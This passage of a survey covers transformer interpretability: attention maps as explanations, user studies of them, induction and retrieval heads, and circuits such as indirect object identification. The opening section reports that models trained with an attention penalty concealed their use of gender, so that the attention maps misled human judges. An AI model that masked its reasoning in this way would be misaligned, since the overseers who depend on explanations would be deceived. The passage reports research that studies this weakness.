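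In one task, the models had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, and the forbidden words were those that revealed gender. The researchers had made the data unbalanced so that gender helped. In another, the models identified gender from pronouns. In the third, they judged a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the whole review was forbidden. The table shows accuracy, with the attention on forbidden words in brackets:

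| Task and model | Forbidden words removed | Ordinary training | With penalty (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.4% (0.08%) |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% (99.7%) | 97.1% (below 0.001%) |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (below 0.000001%) |
| Film review, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% (96.2%) | 90.7% (below 0.01%) |
| Film review, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 60.6% (0.04%) |

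For BERT, the attention figure is the largest share of attention that any head gives to the forbidden words from the special token used for classification. The penalised models could not have stayed so accurate without using the forbidden words, although the BiLSTM did lose accuracy on film reviews.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the models did this, which match the two mechanical problems with attention weights. The simple model made the vectors of forbidden words longer, which compensated for their small weights. The BiLSTM passed information from the forbidden words to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set its attention to pronouns to zero, it still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time. The simple model's accuracy fell to about 50% because it could not move information between words. In BERT, the researchers blocked attention between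 forbidden words and other words to stop information spreading this way.

Ordinary training has no such penalty, so this doesn't show that attention maps usually hide what a model uses. But an attention map can't prove that a model ignores gender unless we also know how the developers trained it.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases where a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a particular word with cases where it failed. In the difficult cases that produced most failures, attention to the forbidden word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, while attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 either way. Average attention therefore could not explain why some instructions worked. But these averages cover all heads and layers, so they could hide large differences in a few heads that decide the outcome.

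### What people learn from attention maps

Attention weights that are an imperfect guide to which words mattered might still help people judge a model, or they might give them false confidence. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students biographies with words highlighted according to a BiLSTM's attention. For each of 50 biographies per model, the students said whether gender had influenced the prediction. They answered yes for 66% of predictions from the ordinary model and for none from the model with the penalty, although both models used gender and were about 96% accurate.

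The students also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured the reasons for the predictions. The manipulated map scored 2.67, close to the ordinary map's 3.00. The manipulated map still highlighted reasonable words such as "medicine", which probably made it convincing. Only three students gave ratings, but they agreed almost perfectly.

Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, tested whether attention maps help people predict if a transformer will answer a question about an image correctly. Participants saw the image and the question, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions. One group also saw a map of where in the image the model attended. Five people judged each item, giving 3,300 ratings without maps and 3,000 with them. Participants predicted correctly 57.18% of the time without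 maps and 56.87% with them.

The maps failed because they looked much the same whether the model was right or wrong. People expected a correct answer when the map highlighted the part of the image they considered relevant. But the correlation between the model's attention and where humans had looked was 0.32 for correct answers and 0.31 for wrong ones. For instance, when asked what kind of truck was in a picture, the model attended to the truck but answered "pickup" when it was a dump truck.

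Ray and colleagues then added error maps, which come from a separate network trained to predict when the model will fail. With these and better-chosen attention maps, participants' accuracy rose to about 60%. In one of the two versions, participants recognised 60.4% of the model's failures, up from 49.3% without explanations. But their accuracy on the model's correct answers fell from 64.0% to 59.5%, so part of the gain came from expecting more mistakes.

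Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran a larger study with 180 people from a university's psychology pool. Nine groups learned about an image classifier that identified birds. Five groups saw heat maps of important image regions, three saw explanations based on concepts or on contrasts with other images, and one saw no explanations. Everyone then predicted which images the classifier would get right.

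The groups that saw heat maps did not do significantly better than the group without explanations. People who saw how much a concept such as "striped" had influenced the result, or how an image would have to change to get a different label, did better. The classifier was a convolutional network called VGG-16, and the heat maps came from methods such as Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, so the study did not test transformer attention despite its title. The results are evidence that highlighting image regions may not help people even when those regions are important to the model.

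*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of text highlighting with specialists. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by study type, such as systematic review or randomised trial. They saw predictions from XLNet, a transformer that was very accurate at this task (average F1 score of 0.97). They saw the abstracts either plain or with attention weights shown by background colour, text brightness or a bar under each word.

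The experts rated the highlighted words low for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. For systematic reviews, background colour averaged 2.58 and bars 1.75. The model's predicted probability, shown as a single number, averaged above 4 for every type of article. In a workload questionnaire, the experts reported the least frustration and the best performance with no highlighting, though they were already used to the plain format. Background colour required less mental effort than plain text. The study did not measure whether the experts classified articles more accurately with highlighting, and ratings from five people may not represent other physicians.

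Both transformer studies with a plain attention map averaged the last layer's weights over its heads. In BERT, attention corresponds least to the input words in the last layers, so using the last layer may have been a poor choice. When Ray and colleagues instead selected the single head whose map best separated right from wrong answers, the map's correlation with human attention was still only 0.35 for correct answers and 0.31 for wrong ones. They showed participants that map only together with an error map, so the effect of the attention map alone on participants' predictions is unknown.

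## Heads whose pattern shows their role: position, grammar, copying and retrieval

Most of the maps in these user studies averaged several heads. Researchers who examined heads one at a time found some whose patterns follow a simple rule, such as "attend to the previous token" or "attend from a direct object to its verb". A convincing rule should predict the head's attention better than a cruder rule does, and removing the head should harm the behaviour the rule describes.

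### Heads that attend by position

A previous-token head attends from each token to the previous one, so its pattern has a bright line directly below the main diagonal. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined all 144 heads of the smaller BERT model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads put more than half their weight on the previous token on average. Another five put more than half on the next token, which is possible because BERT has no causal mask.

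Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found a previous-token head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small. To tell heads that respond to position from heads that respond to content, they measured how much a pattern changes from one sentence to the next:

variability = Σ |a_ij − ā_ij| / (2 Σ a_ij)

Here ā_ij is the average weight from position i to position j over all sentences, and both sums run over all sentences and positions. A head with the same pattern for every sentence scores 0. The previous-token head scored 0.004, the lowest in the model.

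The same head also put 42% of its attention weight on pairs of grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun, the highest share of any head in GPT-2 small. But 42% of neighbouring token pairs in these sentences were related, so any head that always attends to the previous token would get this result. Without the variability measure, researchers could easily have mistaken the head for one that tracks grammar.

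### Heads that follow grammar

Clark and colleagues guarded against this mistake by comparing each head with a fixed-distance rule. They took newspaper sentences in which linguists had marked the grammatical relations, and counted how often the word with a head's largest weight was the correct partner. The rule to beat always picks the word at one distance, such as two words to the left, using whichever distance works best for that relation. These are the results for the best head in each case:

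| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and its verb | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessive and its noun | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Adjective and its noun | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Noun that modifies another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
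| Subject and its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some heads clearly track one grammatical relation, and their accuracy can't be explained by a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. For other relations, the best head is barely more accurate than that rule, and no single head handles grammar as a whole. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the attention weights of all heads, together with word vectors, and it found the right grammatical partner for 77% of words. The grammatical information is therefore spread over many heads.

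One head also linked mentions of the same person or thing. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word and 69% for a more elaborate set of rules.

These accuracies ignore BERT's special tokens, so a head can put most of its weight on a separator and still count as accurate. In the direct-object head, objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator, as one would expect of a head that is inactive most of the time. Clark and colleagues also didn't remove any of these heads, so the accuracies show that the patterns follow grammar but not that BERT relies on them.

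In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed heads from models that translate English into other languages. They studied the encoder, which reads the English sentence and has six layers of eight heads. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. They called it syntactic if, for some grammatical relation, its accuracy was at least 10% higher than that of always picking the word at the best fixed distance. In an English–Russian model trained on WMT, a standard translation dataset, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for the fixed distance. For a verb's subject, the figures were 45% and 35%, but in a model trained on film subtitles they were 77% and 45%. Voita and colleagues suggest that subtitles require more attention to the subject because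 they use "I" and "you" far more often.

To find out which heads the model needs, they multiplied each head's output by a gate g_i and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

L = translation loss + λ Σ_i P(g_i ≠ 0)

The gates are random during training, which makes the penalty differentiable, but they ended up almost fully open or almost fully closed. In the WMT model, closing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to human translations, by only 0.15 points. In the subtitle model, closing 44 lowered it by 0.25. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had heads of every type the researchers had identified, so the recognisable heads tended to be closed last.

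This is good evidence that the positional and grammatical roles are useful for translation. It doesn't show that the 38 closed heads did nothing in the original model, because the encoder kept training and the remaining heads could take over their functions. Some evidently did, since positional heads also began to track grammatical relations as the number of heads fell.

Models trained from scratch with equally few heads translated somewhat worse than the pruned ones. The most heavily pruned WMT model, which had also lost most of its heads outside the encoder, scored 28.90, compared with 28.41 for its counterpart trained from scratch. Extra heads may therefore help a model develop useful head roles during training, even if they can be removed later.

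Both studies are early and used small models that see a whole sentence at once. Current language models are far larger and can't attend to later words, so the studies' figures are weak evidence of how common grammatical heads are in them.

### Induction heads

Vig and Belinkov singled out another head in GPT-2 small, which concentrated its attention on words in repeated phrases. It attended further back than any other head, 14.2 tokens on average, but had one of the lowest entropies. This is the pattern of an induction head. On repeated text, the pattern is a bright line parallel to the main diagonal, because each token in the second copy attends to the token that followed it in the first.

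Given a sequence A B … A, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. In the small models where Elhage and colleagues first described the mechanism, it takes two heads in different layers. Suppose the text is "Mrs Dursley saw Mrs", with each word as one token:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from "Dursley" to "Mrs". It adds to the residual stream at "Dursley" the information that the preceding token was "Mrs". It does the same at every other position.
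2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at the second "Mrs" from the current token, and its keys from what the previous-token head has written. The query therefore matches the key at "Dursley", because that is where the preceding token was "Mrs".
3. The induction head attends to "Dursley", and its OV circuit copies that token, which makes "Dursley" a more likely continuation.

With invented scores of 10 for a match, 5 for the start token and 0 for everything else, the calculation at the second "Mrs" looks like this:

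| Token | Preceding token, as written by the earlier head | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | none | 5 | 0.007 |
| Mrs | start token | 0 | below 0.001 |
| Dursley | Mrs | 10 | 0.993 |
| saw | Dursley | 0 | below 0.001 |
| Mrs | saw | 0 | below 0.001 |

At "saw", which has not occurred before, no key matches, so the induction head is dormant and puts 98% of its weight on the start token.

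The head attends to "Dursley" only because of the token before it, and the identity of "Dursley" itself doesn't affect the score. This is K-composition, as in the Zambia example. A one-layer model can't do this because it has no earlier head to write the preceding token into the key.

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help there, but the heads still attended to the right places. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) used this test to define an induction head as any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's probability.

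This definition is easy to apply to models of any size, but it describes only behaviour, which different mechanisms can produce. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one to form its query. This mechanism changes the query instead of the key, and needs no previous-token head.

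### How much induction heads explain

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later tokens better. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with at least two layers, this difference jumped from below 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period. Neither change occurred in one-layer models.

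The new behaviour also caused errors. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursley" after the name had appeared several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

To test whether the timing was a coincidence, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key was a learned mixture of the current token's key and the previous one's:

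new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

This supplies what the previous-token head normally provides. One-layer models then showed the jump in in-context learning, and models with two or more layers showed it earlier, as the hypothesis predicts.

The most direct evidence came from removing heads. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. But the researchers did not run this test on their large models, and they rated their own evidence accordingly:

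| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads cause some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They cause most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The main alternative explanation for large models is that many kinds of cooperation between layers become possible at the same time, and induction heads are only the easiest result to recognise. Each large model also had only 15 saved checkpoints, so two changes that happened at different times could seem simultaneous.

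Later work supplies some of the missing causal evidence. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters had to predict artificial token sequences. Removing all induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance, while the largest did much worse but stayed above it. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This shows that ordinary language models need induction heads to predict such sequences well, a narrower claim than the one about most in-context learning.

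*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial theory of why the heads appear so suddenly. The researchers studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training moves the parameters within a space of only 19 dimensions, and found that three of these account for the emergence of the head. The time until the head emerges grows with the square of the text's length.

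Some heads that show the induction pattern on a structured prompt are not induction heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-J, a language model, on prompts containing several worked examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals. The heads with the largest effect on the answer attended mostly to the outputs of the earlier examples, much as induction heads would, but some of them did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) likewise treats these heads and induction heads as distinct but correlated groups.

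### Matching on meaning or sound

An induction head can also match tokens that aren't identical. In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that passed the random-token test and also attended to the next word to be translated when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Its attention followed a diagonal line except where the word order differed between languages. Another head handled lines such as "July lion: 0" and "purple snake: 2", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From the colon, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the matching type, although each type makes up only about a quarter of the lines.

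Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models have separate heads for copying tokens and for copying whole words or concepts. The concept-level heads attend to the last token of a multi-token word. Concept-level heads matter for tasks such as translating words, while token-level heads matter for copying nonsense. When the researchers removed the token-level heads, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

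The clearest account of an inexact match describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that responds to rhyme. In a poem with one line ending in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", Luger and colleagues saw the head attend from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred before, so the head could not have been doing literal induction. They broke the attention score down into pairs of features, as Kamath and colleagues had done for a model that completes "Aunt" with "Sally". In the main pair, the query feature was for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature was for a line break after an "ee" sound. In literal induction, the query feature would be "the current token is X" and the key feature "the preceding token was X".

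Only the QK circuit was inexact. As in ordinary induction, the head copied the token it attended to, which made a line break more likely after "gleam".

This example comes from the texts that activate the head most strongly, and it also performs literal induction. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. Literal copying was more common in early layers and inexact matching in the middle ones. The usual induction score counts only literal matches, so it can miss heads that match inexactly.

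### Retrieval heads

A model may also have to find one relevant sentence among tens of thousands of words and repeat part of it. Researchers test this by planting a sentence, the "needle", in unrelated text and asking about it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this test in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* to identify the heads that do the copying.

Suppose the needle mentions eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. A head gets credit for the word "sandwich" if the model generates "sandwich" while the head's largest weight is on "sandwich" in the needle. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies in this way:

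retrieval score = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

Here k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h is the set that head h copies. A head that copies nine of a needle's ten tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens with the needle at different depths. They called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head.

Only 3% to 6% of heads passed this threshold in models from four families, while 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. Models further trained for chat or longer texts kept the original model's retrieval heads, and their head scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the original's.

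Removing the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50 out of 100. Removing random heads did much less damage. Without its retrieval heads, one model answered fluently but wrongly, naming the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the sandwich in the park. When models failed with no heads removed, their retrieval heads were often dormant, attending to the first token.

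The needle test resembles the test used to select the heads, so a large effect there is unsurprising and results on other tasks are more informative. Removing retrieval heads from Mistral-7B lowered its F1 score on questions about recent news articles by 9.2% in one setting and 23.1% in another. It also impaired step-by-step reasoning, in which the model has to refer back to the question, but hardly affected answers given directly from memory.

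*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) studied three models that combine attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text. With all attention removed, the models never found the needle, even when the prompt repeated the text. The paper's summary reports near-perfect retrieval with only 15% of heads, but the detailed results for the largest model show a decline beginning at 27 of 32 heads per layer. The evidence that retrieval needs attention is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 15% figure.

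### Which heads count as retrieval heads

The retrieval score recognises only literal copying. A head that finds the relevant passage but passes on its meaning gets no credit, as *DySCO* (2026) points out. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore select heads by how much attention the question pays to the relevant document d*:

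score(h) = Σ_{i in question} Σ_{j in d*} a_ij

They used a few examples from realistic tasks and typically kept the top 1% to 2% of heads. Using these heads' attention to select the relevant parts of a long text improved results on two reasoning benchmarks by more than 10% over giving the model the full text. This score doesn't require copying, but it ignores what the heads write to the residual stream.

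Different scores select partly different heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compared two scores, one based on where a head's largest weight falls and the other on copying. Their rank correlation in OLMo was only 0.54. Removing the heads that the first score selected destroyed the model's recall, while removing random heads did not. So the selected heads matter for recall, but the list is not unique or complete.

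Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, dispute that there is a fixed set of retrieval heads. They applied Wu and colleagues' criterion separately to each generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads met it for any one token, but 238 of the 1,024 heads met it at least once, and the set changed a lot from one token to the next. Removing the heads that were active at each step hurt performance more than removing the same number of heads with the highest average scores.

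Their figures are more consistent with a fixed set of heads than this suggests. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of heads in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap between the active heads and the 20 heads with the highest average scores was 0.35. For a typical step with 13 active heads, this means that eight or nine of them were in the top 20.

With the top 100 heads, the overlap fell to 0.124, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that even a larger fixed set misses most active heads. But the overlap between 13 heads and a set of 100 can't exceed 0.13, so nearly all 13 must have been in the set. Most retrieval in this test therefore came from a fixed tenth of the model's heads, with different members active at different tokens. Wu and colleagues had described something similar in a version of Llama-2-7B, where 12 heads were active in every test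 and weaker ones were active only for certain words.

It is also unclear how far retrieval heads differ from induction heads. Wu and colleagues argue that induction heads continue repeated patterns, while retrieval heads pass on whatever the context requires. In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the two more alike. They computed the keys for a text before any question existed, then had the model read each question separately, and selected the 16 heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose queries best matched the answer's location. In texts of 128,000 tokens, the 2,048 tokens that these heads helped select contained the answer for 80.9% of questions, compared with 69.3% for a standard keyword search.

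These heads match tokens, and in Llama and Mistral they behaved much like induction heads. But they can't be matching only identical words, because the method beat keyword search by up to 24.2 points on a benchmark where the question and the relevant sentence share no words. They therefore resemble the induction heads that match on meaning, and some heads probably belong to both categories.

### What these heads have in common, and how many remain

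These heads usually attend to one target at a time: the previous token, a verb, the token after an earlier match, or a word in the needle. A single target produces a line or a few bright cells, which are easy to see and to detect with simple scores. The tasks are also common in ordinary text, where neighbouring words belong together and names recur, so a model benefits from dedicating a head to them. Researchers could also check each role against something outside the model, such as a linguist's annotations, a repeated random sequence or the position of the needle, without a theory of how the rest of the network works.

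These conditions determine which heads researchers find, but the heads that meet them aren't necessarily the most important. Voita and colleagues measured importance by tracing each head's contribution to the output of their translation models. The most important head in the first layer spread its attention widely, and they worked out that it favoured the rarest words in the sentence. In the subtitle model, it put its largest weight on the rarest word 66% of the time, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common words. Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT's lower layers that put at most about 10% of their weight on any one word, so their output was close to an average of the sentence. Such an average may well be useful, but the attention pattern doesn't show what it is useful for.

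The labelled heads are a minority. Clark and colleagues list the best head for each of 14 grammatical relations, but some heads are best at several, so the list contains only nine different heads. Adding the nine positional heads and the one that links mentions gives at most 19 of BERT's 144 heads, or 13%. In the larger models that Wu and colleagues tested, about 5% of heads are retrieval heads, and some of those may also be induction heads.

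Many of the remaining heads may be dormant on most text. In GPT-2 small, Vig and Belinkov found heads that sent more than 97% of their attention to the first token. Others are active but hard to read, especially in the middle layers, where Luger and colleagues found that the attended tokens reveal less about a head's role than in early layers. Even a labelled head may do more than its label describes. Luger and colleagues conclude from their own and earlier work that a head's behaviour across ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow test suggests.

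## Heads whose role was found by intervening on a task

Many active heads have patterns that match no simple rule. Researchers can still learn what such a head does by choosing a task, changing the head's output and measuring how the model's answer changes.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this approach to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. One way to solve it is to detect that "John" occurs twice and choose the other name. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences.

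### Patching one head at a time

The method needs a quantity to measure and a second prompt for comparison. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

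The second prompt has the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Peter gave a book to". No name repeats, so no single name is the right answer. In the basic test, called activation patching, the researchers run the model on the original prompt but replace one head's output with its output from the second prompt. If the logit difference falls a lot, the head was supplying information that helped the model choose "Mary".

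In ordinary activation patching, a change to one head's output spreads through every later head that reads from it, which makes it hard to tell what the patched head does directly. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which holds the other heads' outputs fixed so that the change reaches only a chosen receiver, such as the final logits or the queries of certain heads. Everything after the receiver runs as usual. They first found the heads that directly affect the logits, then made those heads the next receivers, and continued back towards the input.

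### The indirect object circuit

The search led to 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, in seven classes. This is what they do in the example sentence, roughly in order:

| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | Records at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
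| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | Same signal, by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | varies | Replaces the name movers if they are missing |

The name movers give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59 and copy what they attend to. Passing the vectors of names directly through these heads' OV circuits put the same name among the five most likely tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

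Wang and colleagues applied path patching to the name movers' queries to find out why these heads prefer "Mary" to "John". This identified the four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, here "John"), which attend from "to" to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51 and make the model less likely to predict "John". When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Someone who saw only the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns might guess that they help the model predict "John".

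The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and information about where it first occurred. To separate the two, the researchers patched in outputs from sentences with different names or swapped positions. Reversing only the name information cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing only the position information cut it to −0.99, which means "John" had the higher logit.

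The position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. The induction heads attend to "went", the token after the first "John", as they normally would. But the circuit uses their output to locate the first "John" rather than to predict "went", so a head with a well-known role can serve a different purpose in a particular task.

Wang and colleagues did not determine what the position information encoded, but they suspected it was the distance between the two mentions of "John", because adding text before the sentence made no difference. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers and found that the model instead tracks whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". One feature was active on repeated names that had first appeared before "and", and another on those that had first appeared after it.

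They tested this by patching the outputs of the two layers that contain the main induction heads. In one test, the outputs came from sentences with different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept about 93% of its logit difference, relative to a baseline with these outputs set to zero. When the only change was to replace "and" with "alongside", it kept about 43%.

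This also means that "inhibition" describes only some of what the S-inhibition heads do. They turn attention away from the name after "and" in "When Mary and John went", but in "When John and Mary went", where the name after "and" is the right answer, part of their effect is to raise attention to it.

### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They chose the eight with the largest effects after the removal and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two attended mainly to "John".

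Removing the name movers, with no other test, would therefore have made them look unimportant. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but they did not test this.

### Is the circuit sufficient and complete?

To test whether the circuit is sufficient, the researchers replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages over the three-name prompts. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, which fell 0.46 short. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, so passing this test doesn't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

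Completeness was tested by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains all the relevant heads, the removal should affect both equally. The 26-head circuit did well on this test for random heads and for whole classes of heads, while the 13-head circuit did not. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the 26-head circuit and the full model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit must therefore leave out something important.

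Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a new kind of error. The model relies on finding the repeated name, so repeating both names should cause errors. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name 23% of the time when "Mary had a good day" was inserted before the last sentence, compared with 0.7% without it. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

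*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) adds support by recovering three of the circuit's main connections without patching. It traced how much each earlier component contributed to a head's queries, keys or values. Among heads after the first layer, the expected class of head appeared in at least 95% of traces, with a median rank of third or better. But components in the first layer also ranked high, even on prompts without a repeated name, so a component can contribute a lot to an answer without doing anything specific to the task.

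Patching has the opposite limitation, because it detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both the original and the three-name prompt need a name after "to", so a head that makes the model predict a name would have much the same output on both, and patching would miss it. The circuit explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names in sentences built from 15 templates, but not how it determines that the next word should be a name. It also omits the MLPs, although the model can't do the task without those after the first layer.

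A label such as "name mover" is therefore justified only as a description of a head's effect on this choice in these sentences. Finding out what the head does elsewhere requires separate tests.

### Copy suppression

The two negative name movers seem harmful on this task because they lower the logit of the right answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from 0), on ordinary web text and found a more general role, which they call copy suppression. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

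So where the head attends depends on what the model is about to predict, which the attention pattern doesn't show. The researchers checked this mechanism by examining the head's weights for the whole vocabulary. For 96% of tokens, when the prediction of the token was used as the query, the token's own key got the highest score. For 85% of tokens, the token was among the ten that the head suppressed most when attending to it.

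They then removed everything from the head except copy suppression. They kept its output only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from this output they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit. The share of the head's effect that this explains is

share explained = 1 − D_reduced / D_removed

Here D_reduced is the average change in the model's predictions with the reduced head, and D_removed is the change when the researchers replace the head's direct effect with its average. Both use KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The result was 76.9%.

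This evidence is unusually thorough because it covers ordinary text instead of one kind of sentence. The reduced head still used its real attention weights on the tokens it kept, so the 76.9% figure doesn't measure how well copy suppression predicts the attention pattern. McDougall and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

Copy suppression also explains part of how later heads compensate when researchers remove the name movers. The model then predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less, which accounts for 39% of the compensation. Backup heads compensate differently. They normally attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so removing the name movers makes them attend to it more.

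GPT-2 medium has similar heads, and the Pythia models have weaker ones, but McDougall and colleagues did not work out the mechanism in those models. They also don't know why such heads form. The heads may keep the model from being too confident, since removing head 10.7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident.

### Successor heads

If a head attends to the last number in a list, "6", its attention pattern doesn't show whether the head copies the "6" or produces a "7". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that take an item in a sequence and produce the next one.

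Gould and colleagues used tokens from eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. They passed each token through the model's first MLP and then through one head's OV circuit, as if the head attended only to that token. For "Monday", a head succeeds if it gives "Tuesday" a higher logit than any other day. They call it a successor head if it succeeds on more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though some models, such as GPT-2 large, had none.

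This first test shows what a head can do but not whether the model uses it. The researchers collected 64 prompts from real text, each ending just before the next number or letter in a list. They then removed each head's direct effect on the output of Pythia-1.4B, one head at a time. Removing the successor head's effect lowered the logit of the right answer the most on all 64 prompts.

They also investigated how one head can handle so many kinds of sequence. A sparse autoencoder on the first MLP's output found ten features that roughly correspond to the last digit of a number. The feature for 2, for example, is present in "2", "32", "second" and "February". If the head uses these features, editing them should change its output in a predictable way:

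vector for "fifth" − k × (feature for 5) + k × (feature for 7) → "eighth"

Here k sets the strength of the edit. The head produced "eighth" after the edit. When the new digit was larger than the old one, edits like this worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They mostly failed when the new digit was smaller, because the head is biased towards larger numbers in a way these features don't capture. They also did not work for days or letters. The digit features are therefore only part of the mechanism.

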